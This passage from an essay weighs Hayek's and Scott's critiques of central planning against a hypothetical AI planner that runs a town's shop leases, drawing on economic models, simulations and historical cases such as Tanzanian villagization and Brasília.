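The fourth premise applies to fewer cases than the others. Gogoll describes a programmer who knows that a piece of software keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it and sees this as a technical choice. Whether the delay harms anyone depends on who the users are. Somebody else in the company knows that, but no price brings the two facts together. The town's court and playground have no prices either. Hayek thought that inherited rules serve a similar purpose there by letting people draw on knowledge they do not themselves have, but a rule about shared walls can't change within days, as the price of tin can.

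### When the head office should own the ovens

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) put Hayek's argument into a model of ownership and ask what changes once AI makes local knowledge transferable.

In one of their examples, two cafés each have a manager and share a head office. Someone has to own the premises and ovens. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Each party then chooses how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbours like to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

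Three parties can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager comes last and joins both the head office and the other manager. In one, she joins only the head office. In the other three, she arrives before the head office and adds only what she could earn by herself, because the managers in the model cannot team up without it. Her reward for extra effort therefore depends on what that effort adds in each of these three situations, with weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

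Ownership affects the last two. Let v be the value of a little extra effort when she works with the head office and one café's assets. If the managers own the cafés, those two situations contribute v/6 + αv/2, where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of v that she could achieve alone. If the head office owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone. But the head office can then run the two cafés together, which multiplies the value of her effort by a coordination factor λ, so her reward is λv/6. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

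λ > 1 + 3α.

The head office always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total above this threshold. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of a manager's effort by more than 60% to pass it.

The threshold does not apply if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. Suppose each café is useless without what its manager knows. When only one manager has joined, the head office gains nothing from owning the other manager's café. The head office therefore has the same incentives whoever owns the ovens, but the managers have stronger incentives if they own them. So the managers should own the ovens, however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

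They think AI removes the assumption it depends on. AI turns paper archives into usable records, learns skills from recordings of people at work, and finds patterns that no person could have listed. A local shopkeeper might once have known best which customer regularly bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find this in the sales data. Once knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

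### A hundred cafés

A head office may have the data and still be unable to attend to it all. If there are N cafés and it can process only K of them, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 101/99, or about 1.204. λ must exceed about 12 if the head office can process 10 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process all 100. So AI could shift the advantage toward central ownership just by raising K, even if coordination became no more valuable.

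These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better below the threshold of 12, for instance if the head office's own investment matters a great deal. The threshold is high partly because the model compares two extremes. In the central case the head office owns all 100 cafés, including the 90 it cannot process, and those 90 managers get no return from working with it. A sensible firm would buy only the ten it can process.

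Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use one λ for every combination of cafés, and they do not estimate λ or α for any real business. Their model does account for people trying less hard when someone else controls what they work with, which enthusiasts for planning tend to forget. The town's baker has less reason to study the tastes of his end of the street if the AI may move him next month. The model leaves out the possibility that he would have discovered something nobody knew, so it does not address whether planning can replace that kind of trial and error.

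### Cookies and satellites

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of the shift in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system at headquarters that sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' market share has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

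Nearly all of this happened before language models existed, so it is evidence about satellites and databases. Other causes, such as private-equity firms buying and merging small businesses, shift the figures in the same direction. The Mrs. Fields case is more informative than the national totals because it shows which decisions moved and what caused the move.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour decentralization. AI may do badly in rare situations that have left little data, and some cues, such as a passing facial expression, are hard to record. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to decide for itself. Even machines cannot foresee every contingency, so a local AI may need authority to deal with the unexpected. Laws may require human decisions, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect cases where people keep an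 advantage to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

Only some of these forces would help the town's residents. If the AI gave each shop its own subordinate AI because central control was too slow, control would be dispersed again, but the shopkeepers would have no more of it than before.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for AI developers, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Its main example is a bank manager whose client, a local businessman, asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she takes in these signs all at once and could not list them.

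One answer is to train a model on recordings of such meetings. The Cosmos Institute admits that this approach has worked for self-driving cars, even though Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. But it argues that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager interprets what a person means, and that more processing power cannot close that gap.

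But the bank only needs to know whether the client will repay, so the model does not have to interpret the meeting as she does. The bank can compare the model's forecasts with hers. The Cosmos Institute says that AI does badly at complicated games of social reasoning, but it reports no such comparison. The history of driving is a reason not to decide in advance which skills are of a different kind.

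It also argues that because someone chose to record the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake, the AI inherits that person's judgment about what matters. This is true, and it is a good reason to distrust a system that works only from forms. But people's attention is selective too, and richer recording leaves less to the choice of whoever designed the form. At most, the argument shows that an AI starts from human judgments, not that those judgments must stay scattered among a thousand bank managers.

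Some of the institute's examples are not tacit knowledge. A farmer who knows that the southeast corner of a field drains badly could say so, and a moisture probe could detect it. The bank manager's stake in the outcome is a stronger point. She pays attention and asks awkward questions because her reputation suffers if she is wrong. An AI could ask questions too, and a bank could train it to care about the answers, but whoever trains it then decides how much weight it gives the client, the bank and the town.

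In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) makes the broader claim that AI is "backward looking" because it learns from records of the past, while entrepreneurs look forward. He relied on a 2023 study that found language models could not generalize beyond their training data. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and no training data contained those proofs, so his general claim has failed. A narrower claim about entrepreneurs may survive, because nobody can check a new product before it goes on sale, whereas a computer can check a proof.

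### Where prices come from

Davidson has a better argument, taken from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who holds that people's knowledge of what they would pay for something comes into being only when they have to choose. If someone asked you out of the blue what you would pay for a can of sparkling water, you probably wouldn't know. You would know at an airport, choosing between a $1.99 can and a free water fountain, and your answer might be different after walking five miles on a hot day.

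An AI with weather data and past sales might predict the choice very well, as Davidson partly concedes, but only because many people had already made similar choices with their own money. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère apply the same reasoning to all prices, which do not exist until people trade.

This objection is harder to answer than the argument from tacit knowledge because it doesn't depend on any weakness in AI. The planner can still let people trade and then record the results, as the town's AI can with bread. But the AI assigns the shop units and sets the rents, so no baker bids against a florist for the corner by the bridge. The AI could find out what the corner is worth to each of them by raising the rent until only one still wanted it, as Lange proposed, but it would then be running an auction.

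Davidson extends the argument to large firms, which look like successful planned economies. He follows the economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that a firm can calculate profit and loss only because outside markets price what it uses, so a single firm that owned everything could not do so. Davidson's example is General Motors, which centralized its controls in the early 1920s and discovered in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. The company responded by making dealers report and paying an outside firm for registration data. This example supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig at least as well as Rothbard, because central management lacked data and solved the problem by collecting more.

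Rothbard's point does matter for the size of the planned area. The town's AI can look up the price of flour and the rents in the next town because people are still trading there. An AI running a whole civilization would have no outside prices to look up. It would have to keep markets running inside its own system or use old prices that became less informative each year.

A planner also needs an objective. Shalizi notes that linear programming requires a weight for every good, which determines, for example, how many towels are worth one bedsheet. The town's index has weights for health, income and satisfaction, but none for individual goods such as towels. No voter could supply the millions of weights needed, and choosing them is as much a value judgment as setting the index. The best-known way around this is to observe what sells, and Shalizi knew of no alternative that gave as much information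 and was as easy to use. But he did not think it was neutral, because a market counts people's wants in proportion to their money and can put a rich person's minor wants ahead of a poor family's need for food.

### A simulated planner that won

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero reported a comparison of a planner and a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received data on households' demand with an error of about 3% and solved x = Ax + d to set output. The market ran for ten rounds, in which firms produced more where margins were better and prices rose where demand exceeded supply. A third system, a "meta-market", had more hedging against shortages. A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and pollution.

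In five simulated worlds set aside for testing, the planner's mean loss was 0.110, against 0.313 for the market and 0.270 for the meta-market. The planner also won in all 100 further worlds. A search for conditions that would make the planner lose found none, but the search ran for only 18 steps in each of five cases.

The design favoured the planner, so Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better. The program assigned the 140 firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors without a firm in a typical world, and it allowed no new firms to enter. It fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The planner had a rule that raised supplies of essential goods toward 94% of demand, which the scoring rewarded, and the market had no similar rule. However, the market's firms could produce without buying inputs, which may have helped the market.

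The planner in the simulation received the full table A and an averaged reading of the local information that was supposed to be hidden. This feature bears most on Hayek's argument, because he said that to give a single mind such data is to "assume the problem away". The simulation confirms that a planner with good data can do the calculations, which Hayek never denied.

A fairer test would give each side only the information visible from its own position and count the resources it used to find out more against it. This would fit the approach of Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who in 2017 treated Hayek's market as an algorithm. They argue that how well it handles information depends on the surrounding institutions, the amount of competition and the kind of knowledge involved. In the reading notes *Hayek, F. A. von (1899–1992)* (2014), Shalizi recommends their essay to anyone trying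 to separate Hayek the social scientist from Hayek the ideologue.

### What people tell the planner

Even a planner with excellent sensors has to ask people some things, and they may lie. A shopkeeper who wants a larger unit will say that his trade needs one. Soviet managers misled planners about their resources and capacities, and Shalizi thought mathematics had no good remedy for that. People lie in markets too, but this particular lie is expensive there because a baker who exaggerates his need for flour has to pay for the extra flour.

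Fernández Salguero also tested a remedy. In his simulation, 1,500 participants reported their needs, either truthfully or inflated by between 15% and 140%, and were penalized if their reports differed too much from an audit's estimate. The audit caught about 91% of the exaggerations, and on average participants did not gain by lying. But the simulation assumed an honest audit that nobody could bribe or mislead. All the participants also lied at once, so the test did not show whether one person could gain by lying while the others told the truth.

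Better AI would make real audits more accurate. It could count the baker's customers and weigh his flour, which would expose most false claims about the present. It would have more trouble checking a claim about what he could do if he tried, since he may be the only person who knows and has a reason to keep quiet.

In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that computation was ever the worst problem with central planning. He thought the danger lay in the planner's power, since Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to take more grain.

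Acemoglu's second worry applies even to societies without a planner. Hayek assumed that many people in a market act on their own separate knowledge. If a few companies supply the AI models that most people consult, a large share of humanity could rely on the same source. Even if the town dismissed its planner and returned every lease to the shopkeepers, they might all ask one model what to stock.

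## Scott's account of failed planning, and whether AI sees better

The town's AI represents the baker as an entry in a lease register, with a trade code, a floor area and a rent. Whoever designed the register chose what to leave out. Hayek's knowledge problem concerns facts that never reach a planner. James C. Scott studied how planners change a society so that the facts can reach them, and why the results are often so bad. An AI that could observe the street directly might avoid the mistakes he described, so his cases are a good test of the value of more detailed observation.

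### Making a society legible

According to Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), early modern European states knew very little about their subjects. They could not tell who owned what or how much a district harvested, so they taxed clumsily. Over several centuries, officials made their societies legible by imposing permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, replacing arrangements that only locals understood with ones that an outside official could understand. When Florence tried to list its inhabitants in 1427, about a third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a fifth did in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside.

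Scott gives a more everyday example in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road between Durham and Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells its users where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance crew trying to reach an injured driver needs to know this one as Route 77.

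Legibility is therefore often a benefit, and Scott says that public health and poor relief depend on it. The danger is that a state can enforce its simplifications. If a land register has room for only one owner per field, and the courts go by the register, villagers who shared the field's grazing lose their right to it.

### Metis and the four conditions

Scott argues that plans leave out metis, a Greek word he uses for practical know-how that people gain only by experience. It overlaps with tacit knowledge but includes much that people could explain if anyone asked. He thinks every formal scheme depends on metis and on informal practices that the scheme cannot create or maintain by itself. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, employees do only what the rulebook requires, and production almost stops because the rulebook never contained everything they did.

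High modernism is the confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific principles. Scott calls it a faith that borrowed the prestige of science. Its followers judged by appearance and tended to assume that a village laid out in straight lines would work better than an irregular one.

Neither legibility nor high modernism is enough to cause a catastrophe. Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning required four things together:

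1. The state has simplified nature and society enough to rearrange them.
2. Its planners hold a high-modernist ideology.
3. An authoritarian government is willing to use force to carry out their designs.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

In Scott's account, making a society legible gives the state the means to reshape it, while high-modernist ideology supplies the desire. Scott thinks high modernism could even encourage useful reforms where planners had to bargain with organized citizens.

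### Five colours of nail

Scott uses forestry as his model of how simplifying the description of something can lead people to simplify the thing itself. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and a fall in the revenue it brought. Foresters had been dividing each forest into as many plots as a tree takes years to mature, and felling one plot a year. Their forecasts were poor because they counted a plot of large oaks the same as a plot of thin ones.

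Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees of each size in a surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each man started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then used the volume of a cone to calculate the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, and checked their figures against real trees. With these figures and tables of normal growth, a forester could estimate how much wood a whole forest held and how much it would yield in later years.

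After simplifying their description of the forest, the foresters simplified the forest itself. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one), and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, so that the real trees resembled the standard ones in the tables. An inexperienced crew could now look after the forest by following a few rules.

For a long time the new forests did very well. A crop of trees can take eighty years to mature, and the first crop of Norway spruce made so much money that few foresters went back to mixed woodland. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicinal plants at once, but the tables did not record those losses. Timber production suffered only with the second crop. By clearing dead wood and undergrowth, the foresters had driven out insects, birds and mammals that helped build the soil, and the first spruces had depended on soil left by the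 old forest. Pests that specialize in spruce multiplied, and storms flattened stands in which every tree was the same age. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

The foresters tried to repair the damage while still planting a single species. They put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees. They also raised ant colonies and moved them into the forest, where local schoolchildren tended them.

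More detailed observation would not have been enough to prevent this failure. A camera on every tree in the first generation would have recorded decades of excellent growth. Soil measurements might have revealed the problem, but only to someone who already suspected that the soil mattered. The foresters' failure to anticipate the problem mattered more than their lack of observations, and they had little reason to care about anything but timber.

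### Tanzania's planned villages

At independence, an estimated 11 million of Tanzania's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. President Julius Nyerere wanted them in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to move. But in December 1973 he made the move compulsory, and by 1976 the government had resettled five million farmers and their families (DeLong, 1999, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*). Officials burned many of the old houses to keep people from returning, and warned that only those who moved peacefully would get famine relief.

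About 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming, and their residents had to walk far to reach usable plots. From 1973 to 1975 Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food, and Nyerere said the money would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

Some of this was ignorance. In a rehearsal in the Dodoma region in 1970, planning teams had a single day to plan each village. An AI with soil maps and rainfall records would have chosen better sites. But better maps would not have changed what officials preferred. Administrators liked to put villages along the main roads, where they could easily reach and monitor them. Agricultural officers wanted each crop in its own straight rows, which are easier to inspect, although evidence was growing that mixed planting could be productive and good for the land.

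The government even suppressed villages that already did what Nyerere had asked for. From 1960, young party activists in the remote south-west founded communal villages on their own initiative. There were eventually fifteen, with a school and a milling cooperative that their neighbours envied. When the government ordered every family to grow an acre of fire-cured tobacco, the villagers protested that the crop took too much labour and earned them nothing. In 1968 the government banned their association and seized its assets.

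The town's AI has no superiors to impress and no desire to monitor people as an end in itself. To that extent, the Tanzanian case is evidence against the officials more than against planning. It is still a warning about Scott's third condition, because farmers who knew the sites were bad could not refuse them.

### A capital without street corners

Brasília did less harm. Lúcio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer designed Brazil's new capital in the late 1950s for an empty site on the central plateau, following the principles of the architect Le Corbusier. They put housing, work, shopping and traffic in separate zones. Each group of apartment blocks had about 360 flats and its own nursery and elementary school. The plan gave every resident 25 square metres of green space, UNESCO's ideal figure.

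Brasília's plan eliminated traffic jams, but newcomers complained that the city had no street corners, meaning places to run into people. The first residents coined the word *brasilite*, as if for an illness, to describe how it felt to live there. When the anthropologist James Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in the apartment blocks, to draw a home, every child drew a detached house with a pitched roof.

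The planners had also assumed that the more than 60,000 people who built the city would leave when they finished. Many stayed, squatted on nearby land and organized to demand services and legal title, and politicians who wanted their votes gave in. By 1980, 75% of Brasília's population lived in settlements the plan had not anticipated, while the planned city had fewer than half the 557,000 residents its designers had projected. Unlike the Tanzanian farmers, the builders had political influence, and they won a place to live in the city, although in a poor and distant part of it.

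Scott's explanation of what such plans miss comes mostly from Jane Jacobs, a writer and campaigner whose *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* appeared in 1961. Jacobs once watched from her Manhattan window as a man seemed to coax a small girl to go with him. Before she decided whether to go down, the butcher's wife, the deli owner, two customers from a bar, a fruit seller and a laundryman had come out to watch. The deli owner also kept a drawer of keys that neighbours left for their guests. Nobody had assigned these people to look after the street. They were there because it mixed homes, shops and bars, which brought people past at all hours. City planners separated those uses because the mixture looked disorderly to them.

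The café that closed when the AI moved the baker may have done some of the same work at five in the morning.

### Does Scott choose his cases unfairly?

In his review of Scott's *Seeing Like a State* for the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright tells a story that Scott's readers would not expect. In the early 1970s a couple with no wine-making experience bought a vineyard in the Languedoc and consulted two professors, who said its climate was theoretically ideal. The couple followed the textbook with fanatical care, and critics compared their first vintage to Château Lafite. Seabright says nobody he tells this story to expects it to end well, because people enjoy stories in which experts fail.

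Seabright thinks Scott conflates two arguments. He is persuaded that planners often mistook neatness for success, but not that any plan based on simplification will fail. He considers the second claim trivial if it means only that plans disappoint their keenest supporters, and often false if it means that the world would be better off without such plans. Infant mortality has fallen steeply in the modern era, almost entirely because hygiene and public health replaced folk practices such as cutting the umbilical cord with a dirty sickle. Seabright also objects to listing modern scientific agriculture as a failure alongside Soviet collectivization, which may have killed ten million people.

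Scott had tried to head off the charge of romanticism by writing that practical knowledge often goes with domination and exclusion, and that he opposed only planning that leaves no room for such knowledge. This answers Seabright's criticism of Scott's claims, but not of his choice of evidence. Because the book is made up of failures, it can show how plans fail but not how often.

The forestry case is weaker than it first appears for a related reason. Seabright complains that Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The 20 to 30% fall is from the first crop of spruce, which had grown exceptionally well, not from the old mixed forest. That figure alone does not show that planting spruce was a mistake, even for timber, and it does not account for the wood shortage that the new forests ended.

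### How far Scott agrees with Hayek

The economist Brad DeLong found Scott's book excellent, but complained that Hayek had already made its case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Scott mentions Hayek only a few times and mostly distances himself from his ideas. DeLong suspects that Scott was afraid of seeming to support free markets.

Scott kept his distance because he holds that large-scale capitalism also flattens local life, "with the difference being that, for capitalists, simplification must pay". DeLong calls the claim undemonstrated. Companies bred tasteless tomatoes that machines could pick, but people bought them because they were cheap. Large firms are also full of metis, such as the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode past a supermarket scanner, and a company that tries to eliminate such skills loses business to one that values them. Seabright adds that world trade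 has made shops in different countries more alike while giving most people far more to choose from.

In *Markets and Metis*, Reamer (2024) makes a better case for Scott than Scott did. Hayek admired prices because they pass on only the most essential information, like the dials an engineer watches. Reamer sees a price as a form of legibility too, since it reduces a complicated situation to one number. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how the hens live and ask what they eat. A supermarket shopper has a price and a label, which reveal less about the hens, the workers or the local river as the supply chain grows longer. Reamer argues that deciding which information is essential is partly a political question, because people can reasonably disagree about it.

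DeLong could accept all of this, because it shows that prices leave things out, not that markets do as much damage as forced resettlement. A shopper who cares about hens can still buy from the neighbour, whereas a Tanzanian farmer in 1974 could not choose to stay at home. But the shopper may lose that choice if cheap eggs put the neighbour out of business. Scott might also have as much to regret if the town stopped using its AI and let each shop go to the highest bidder, because a chain with standard fittings could take over the whole street.

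### When planning won

A few studies compare planned and unplanned arrangements directly, which case histories of failure cannot do.

In Nepal, farmers built and run many irrigation systems themselves, while a government agency runs others, often with better engineering. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared well over a hundred of these systems. On average, the farmers' own systems delivered more water to fields at the far end of the canal and produced bigger harvests. Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner attributed this to the need for labour. Farmers near the source could take most of the water, but they share it because they need help from farmers further down to rebuild a crude dam every year. A permanent concrete dam removes that need, so the farmers at the far end lose their bargaining power.

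This is an example of an improvement that damages something its engineers did not see. But it supports the case for dispersed control more than the case for undesigned order, because the farmers deliberately made many of their rules. The comparison was also not an experiment, and the agency's systems tend to be larger and harder to run.

Planning did much better in Tanzania's cities. In the 1970s and 1980s, partly while it was forcing farmers into villages, the government laid out twelve new neighbourhoods on empty land at the edges of seven cities, with World Bank money. It marked out plots, built simple roads and laid water mains. People then paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses. In *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2020) compared these areas with neighbouring land that had also been empty but that people settled without such a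 plan. They looked mainly at buildings within 500 metres of the boundary, where the two sides should otherwise have been much alike.

About three decades later, in the three cities with detailed surveys, houses on the planned side covered about 50% more ground and were 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, which the project had not supplied. Judging by their features, they were worth about 56% more. The researchers used this figure and a model of how much owners choose to invest in a house to calculate that the land was worth at least 86% more. Land in the planned parts of Dar es Salaam, the largest city, costs $160 to $220 per square metre. If that is 86% more than the land next door, which would then cost about $86 to $118, planning added roughly $75 to $100 per square metre, while the project had cost at most $13 per square metre of plot.

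The figure for Dar es Salaam is approximate because it relies on house values from three other cities. Some of the gain may have been drawn from other districts. Richer owners explain part of the difference in housing, but when Michaels and colleagues compared houses with the same owner, at least two-thirds of the gap remained. About 45% of adults in the planned areas had no more than primary schooling, so the well-off had not simply taken over those areas.

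The same programme put roads and water into twelve existing slums. Housing there is now no better than in similar areas nearby, and in some respects worse, although these comparisons are less reliable because people already lived in the slums when the work began. Michaels and his co-authors think that owners of cheap houses had little reason to tear them down and often could not borrow to rebuild, and that the roads and pipes then decayed.

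Nineteenth-century Ohio offers a comparison over a longer period. Some land there followed a centrally planned grid of identical squares that ignored hills and rivers, which is almost a caricature of what Scott warns against. Elsewhere in the state, settlers defined the shape and size of their own plots. *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions* (Libecap and Lueck, 2011) found that the grid brought large gains in land value, which have lasted into the twenty-first century.

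It succeeded because everyone gains from a shared system of boundaries, and no settler can create one alone. Much the same is true of a straight road through land that a hundred families will build on. In both cases the planner fixed what everyone had to share and left people to decide what to put on their plots. Brasília also began on empty land, but its planners decided where people would shop and what their homes would look like from outside.

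Land value is also a narrow measure. It reflects some of a street's charm, because people will pay to live there, but it would leave out much of the benefit of a deli owner keeping a neighbour's keys.

### What a system that reads everything would change

Much of the damage Scott described began with the limits on what clerks could record. Officials with pen and paper could not keep track of every tree in a forest or every name people's neighbours used for them, so they sorted trees into five sizes and registered people by surname. An AI system that can process free text, images and speech has much less need of such categories. It could describe each tree separately, and it could send an ambulance to the right place while Durham and Guilford kept their own names for the road. In the town, it could learn from what shopkeepers said that the café depended on customers from the baker's queue.

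An AI planner that can read places rich in metis (practical local knowledge) without simplifying them is a large improvement, and it removes one of the main reasons states have had for standardizing people's lives. Scott's critique is somewhat weaker against such a planner, at least where the trouble came from crude categories.

Scott attributed narrow vision to officials' aims as well as their limited capacity. They wanted timber and revenue, so they had no interest in describing a whole forest. The town's AI is designed to raise an index. It may have full information about the deli owner's drawer of keys and still give the shop to someone else, if the drawer affects the index only through a slight change in reported satisfaction and the new tenant would raise incomes. The council can add neighbourly services to the index, but only once it has noticed them. The AI has no reason to suggest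 the addition, because its only goal is to raise the existing index.

### Fewer windows

People also change their behavior when a measure has consequences. At the end of the eighteenth century, the French government introduced a tax on doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. France kept the tax until 1917, and Scott says it harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

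A better audit would not have helped, because the houses really did have fewer windows. An AI could measure floor area instead, so families would have no reason to brick up windows. They would have a reason to build smaller houses, but house size is at least what the tax was meant to target.

More detailed observation is therefore a partial remedy. It lets a planner measure what it cares about more directly, so fewer people distort something else by accident. But it also lets measurement affect more of life. An AI that listens to speech could change how people talk, whereas a window tax changed only houses. Suppose the AI learns what residents want by listening to conversations in the market street, and they discover that complaining about the florist tends to raise the florist's rent. Some will complain on purpose, and others will stop talking freely about the florist.

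### Simplifying the town to keep the forecast true

The foresters' second step, making the forest match the tables, also has a counterpart in cities. Planners in Jacobs's time calculated how many square feet of shops a district needed. They then had to make the calculation accurate by keeping out nearby rival shops, which would have drawn customers away.

An AI that can cope with a complicated street has less need to simplify it. It might still do so, because it revises the town every month and has to find out whether each change worked, which is easier if little else is changing. Scott points out that the uniform forest was the nearest thing foresters had to a laboratory, because they could vary the fertilizer and hold nearly everything else constant. Standard leases, fixed opening hours and classes of equal size would make the AI's comparisons clearer in the same way. Whether it would impose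 them depends on how much it would gain from clearer comparisons, and a sufficiently good forecaster might not need them. Nobody has run a town like this, so the size of the effect is a guess.

### Categories that nobody can see

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organize social and economic life "high-tech modernism". Their 2023 essay *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* compares it with bureaucracy and the market, the two older systems that Scott criticized. It sorts people into classes and treats them accordingly, as a bureaucracy does, and keeps adjusting to what they do, as a market does. But people usually cannot see the classes or the adjustments, and because the system learns from their behaviour, its decisions can seem merely to reflect their own wishes.

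This bears on Scott's fourth condition, the weakness of civil society. The old categories were crude, but people knew which ones they were in. A French peasant knew his tax depended on his windows. Brasília's builders knew they were squatters, found one another and organized to defend their land. The Ruvuma villagers all faced the same order to grow tobacco and protested through a common organization, though they lost.

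The town's residents have an elected council and far more freedom than those villagers had. But suppose the AI moves the baker because his shop resembles about forty others in a pattern of several hundred measurements. The pattern has no name and will be different next month. The council could require an explanation in plain language, and the AI could give an honest one. The baker would know why he had to move, but he would not know who the other forty were, and the pattern would have changed by the time he found them.

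## Whether a planner can replace discovery by trial and error

Even if the town's AI had every fact that anybody in the town knows, including what the baker knows but can't put into words, it would still lack the facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether people would like a shop that sells only soup. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge does not cover those facts, because nobody has them to pass on, but he had a stronger argument that does.

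### Contests with no known winner

Nobody would hold a race or a poetry contest if they already knew who would win. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, applies this reasoning to markets. If anyone had all the facts that economic models take as given, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them. Hayek thought competition was worth having because it creates knowledge that nobody had before, including knowledge of which things are goods.

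Discovery by trial and error works by disappointing people. Someone opens a soup shop expecting queues, and whether the queues come or the shop goes bankrupt, the townspeople learn something they could not have looked up. Hayek admitted that this costs a good deal, and that a market produces less than an economy could if one computer contained all the knowledge people had or could acquire. He thought it unfair to judge the market by that standard, because nobody knew how to reach it.

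Hayek's claim is hard to test. To measure what share of the discoverable facts a market had found, an economist would already have to know all of them, and then nobody would need the market to find them. He concluded that we can only compare whole societies, and he thought history clearly showed that those relying on competition had done better. But the planners in that history were human, so it is weak evidence about how well a capable AI could plan.

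### Marbles and the Walkman

The economist Israel Kirzner thought that entrepreneurs contribute what he called alertness, as well as information. In a story of his that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother who can't calm a teething child buys a colourful toy from a travelling salesman for five dollars, and it delights the child. She then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had the information but had not thought of acting on it, and a planner with all the facts might fail in the same way.

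The story is a weak argument against AI, because a program could go through every combination of things in a kitchen, including marbles in a jar. But it would also produce thousands of useless toys, and it would need some way to tell which one would calm the child.

The Cosmos Institute's other example, the Walkman, shows that second difficulty more clearly. Sony co-founder Akio Morita brought it out in 1979 although everyone else at the company opposed the idea. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Morita had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. The institute argues that better surveys would not have led Sony to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it existed.

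An AI that had watched the same beaches might have made the same guess as Morita, but neither could have been sure until people had the chance to buy. Sony was an organization in Hayek's sense, not a spontaneous order, and one of its founders overruled everyone else in it to make the Walkman. The example shows the value of letting firms launch products that nearly everyone expects to fail. But it is a single famous success, and doesn't show how many firms lost money by ignoring their own surveys.

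### Predicting a discovery and making one

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly affected by the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know only later, since anyone who could state a future discovery now would already have made it. Popper applied this argument to machines as well as people, because neither can work out their own future results in advance.

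Popper's argument rules out a thirty-year plan that already allows for everything the AI will learn over that time. It is a much weaker objection to an AI that revises its plans every month. It also applies only to forecasting, and the AI does not need to predict what the shopkeepers will invent if it can invent the same thing first. The argument therefore leaves open whether one planner could search as well as many people can.

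### A civilization at a standstill

In *The Case for Freedom* (FEE, 1960), Hayek imagined a society that acted only on what it agreed was the best available knowledge and banned every attempt that looked wasteful on that basis. Its members might eventually be able to predict the results of everything they did, and so never be disappointed. But they would also have stopped learning, because they would attempt nothing that could surprise them. Civilization would have stopped advancing with many possibilities still untried.

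Whether the town's AI would try a new kind of shop can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the florist's shop adds 100 points a month to the index. Replacing it with an untried kind of shop has a one in twenty chance of adding 300 points a month permanently. Otherwise, the new shop adds 60 points in its first month and closes, and the florist comes back. The trial lowers the expected score for the first month from 100 to 72, so an AI that looked only one month ahead would never try it. But the chance of success adds an average of 10 points to every later month, which makes up the expected loss of 28 points within three more months. An AI that maximized the score for the whole year would therefore go ahead.

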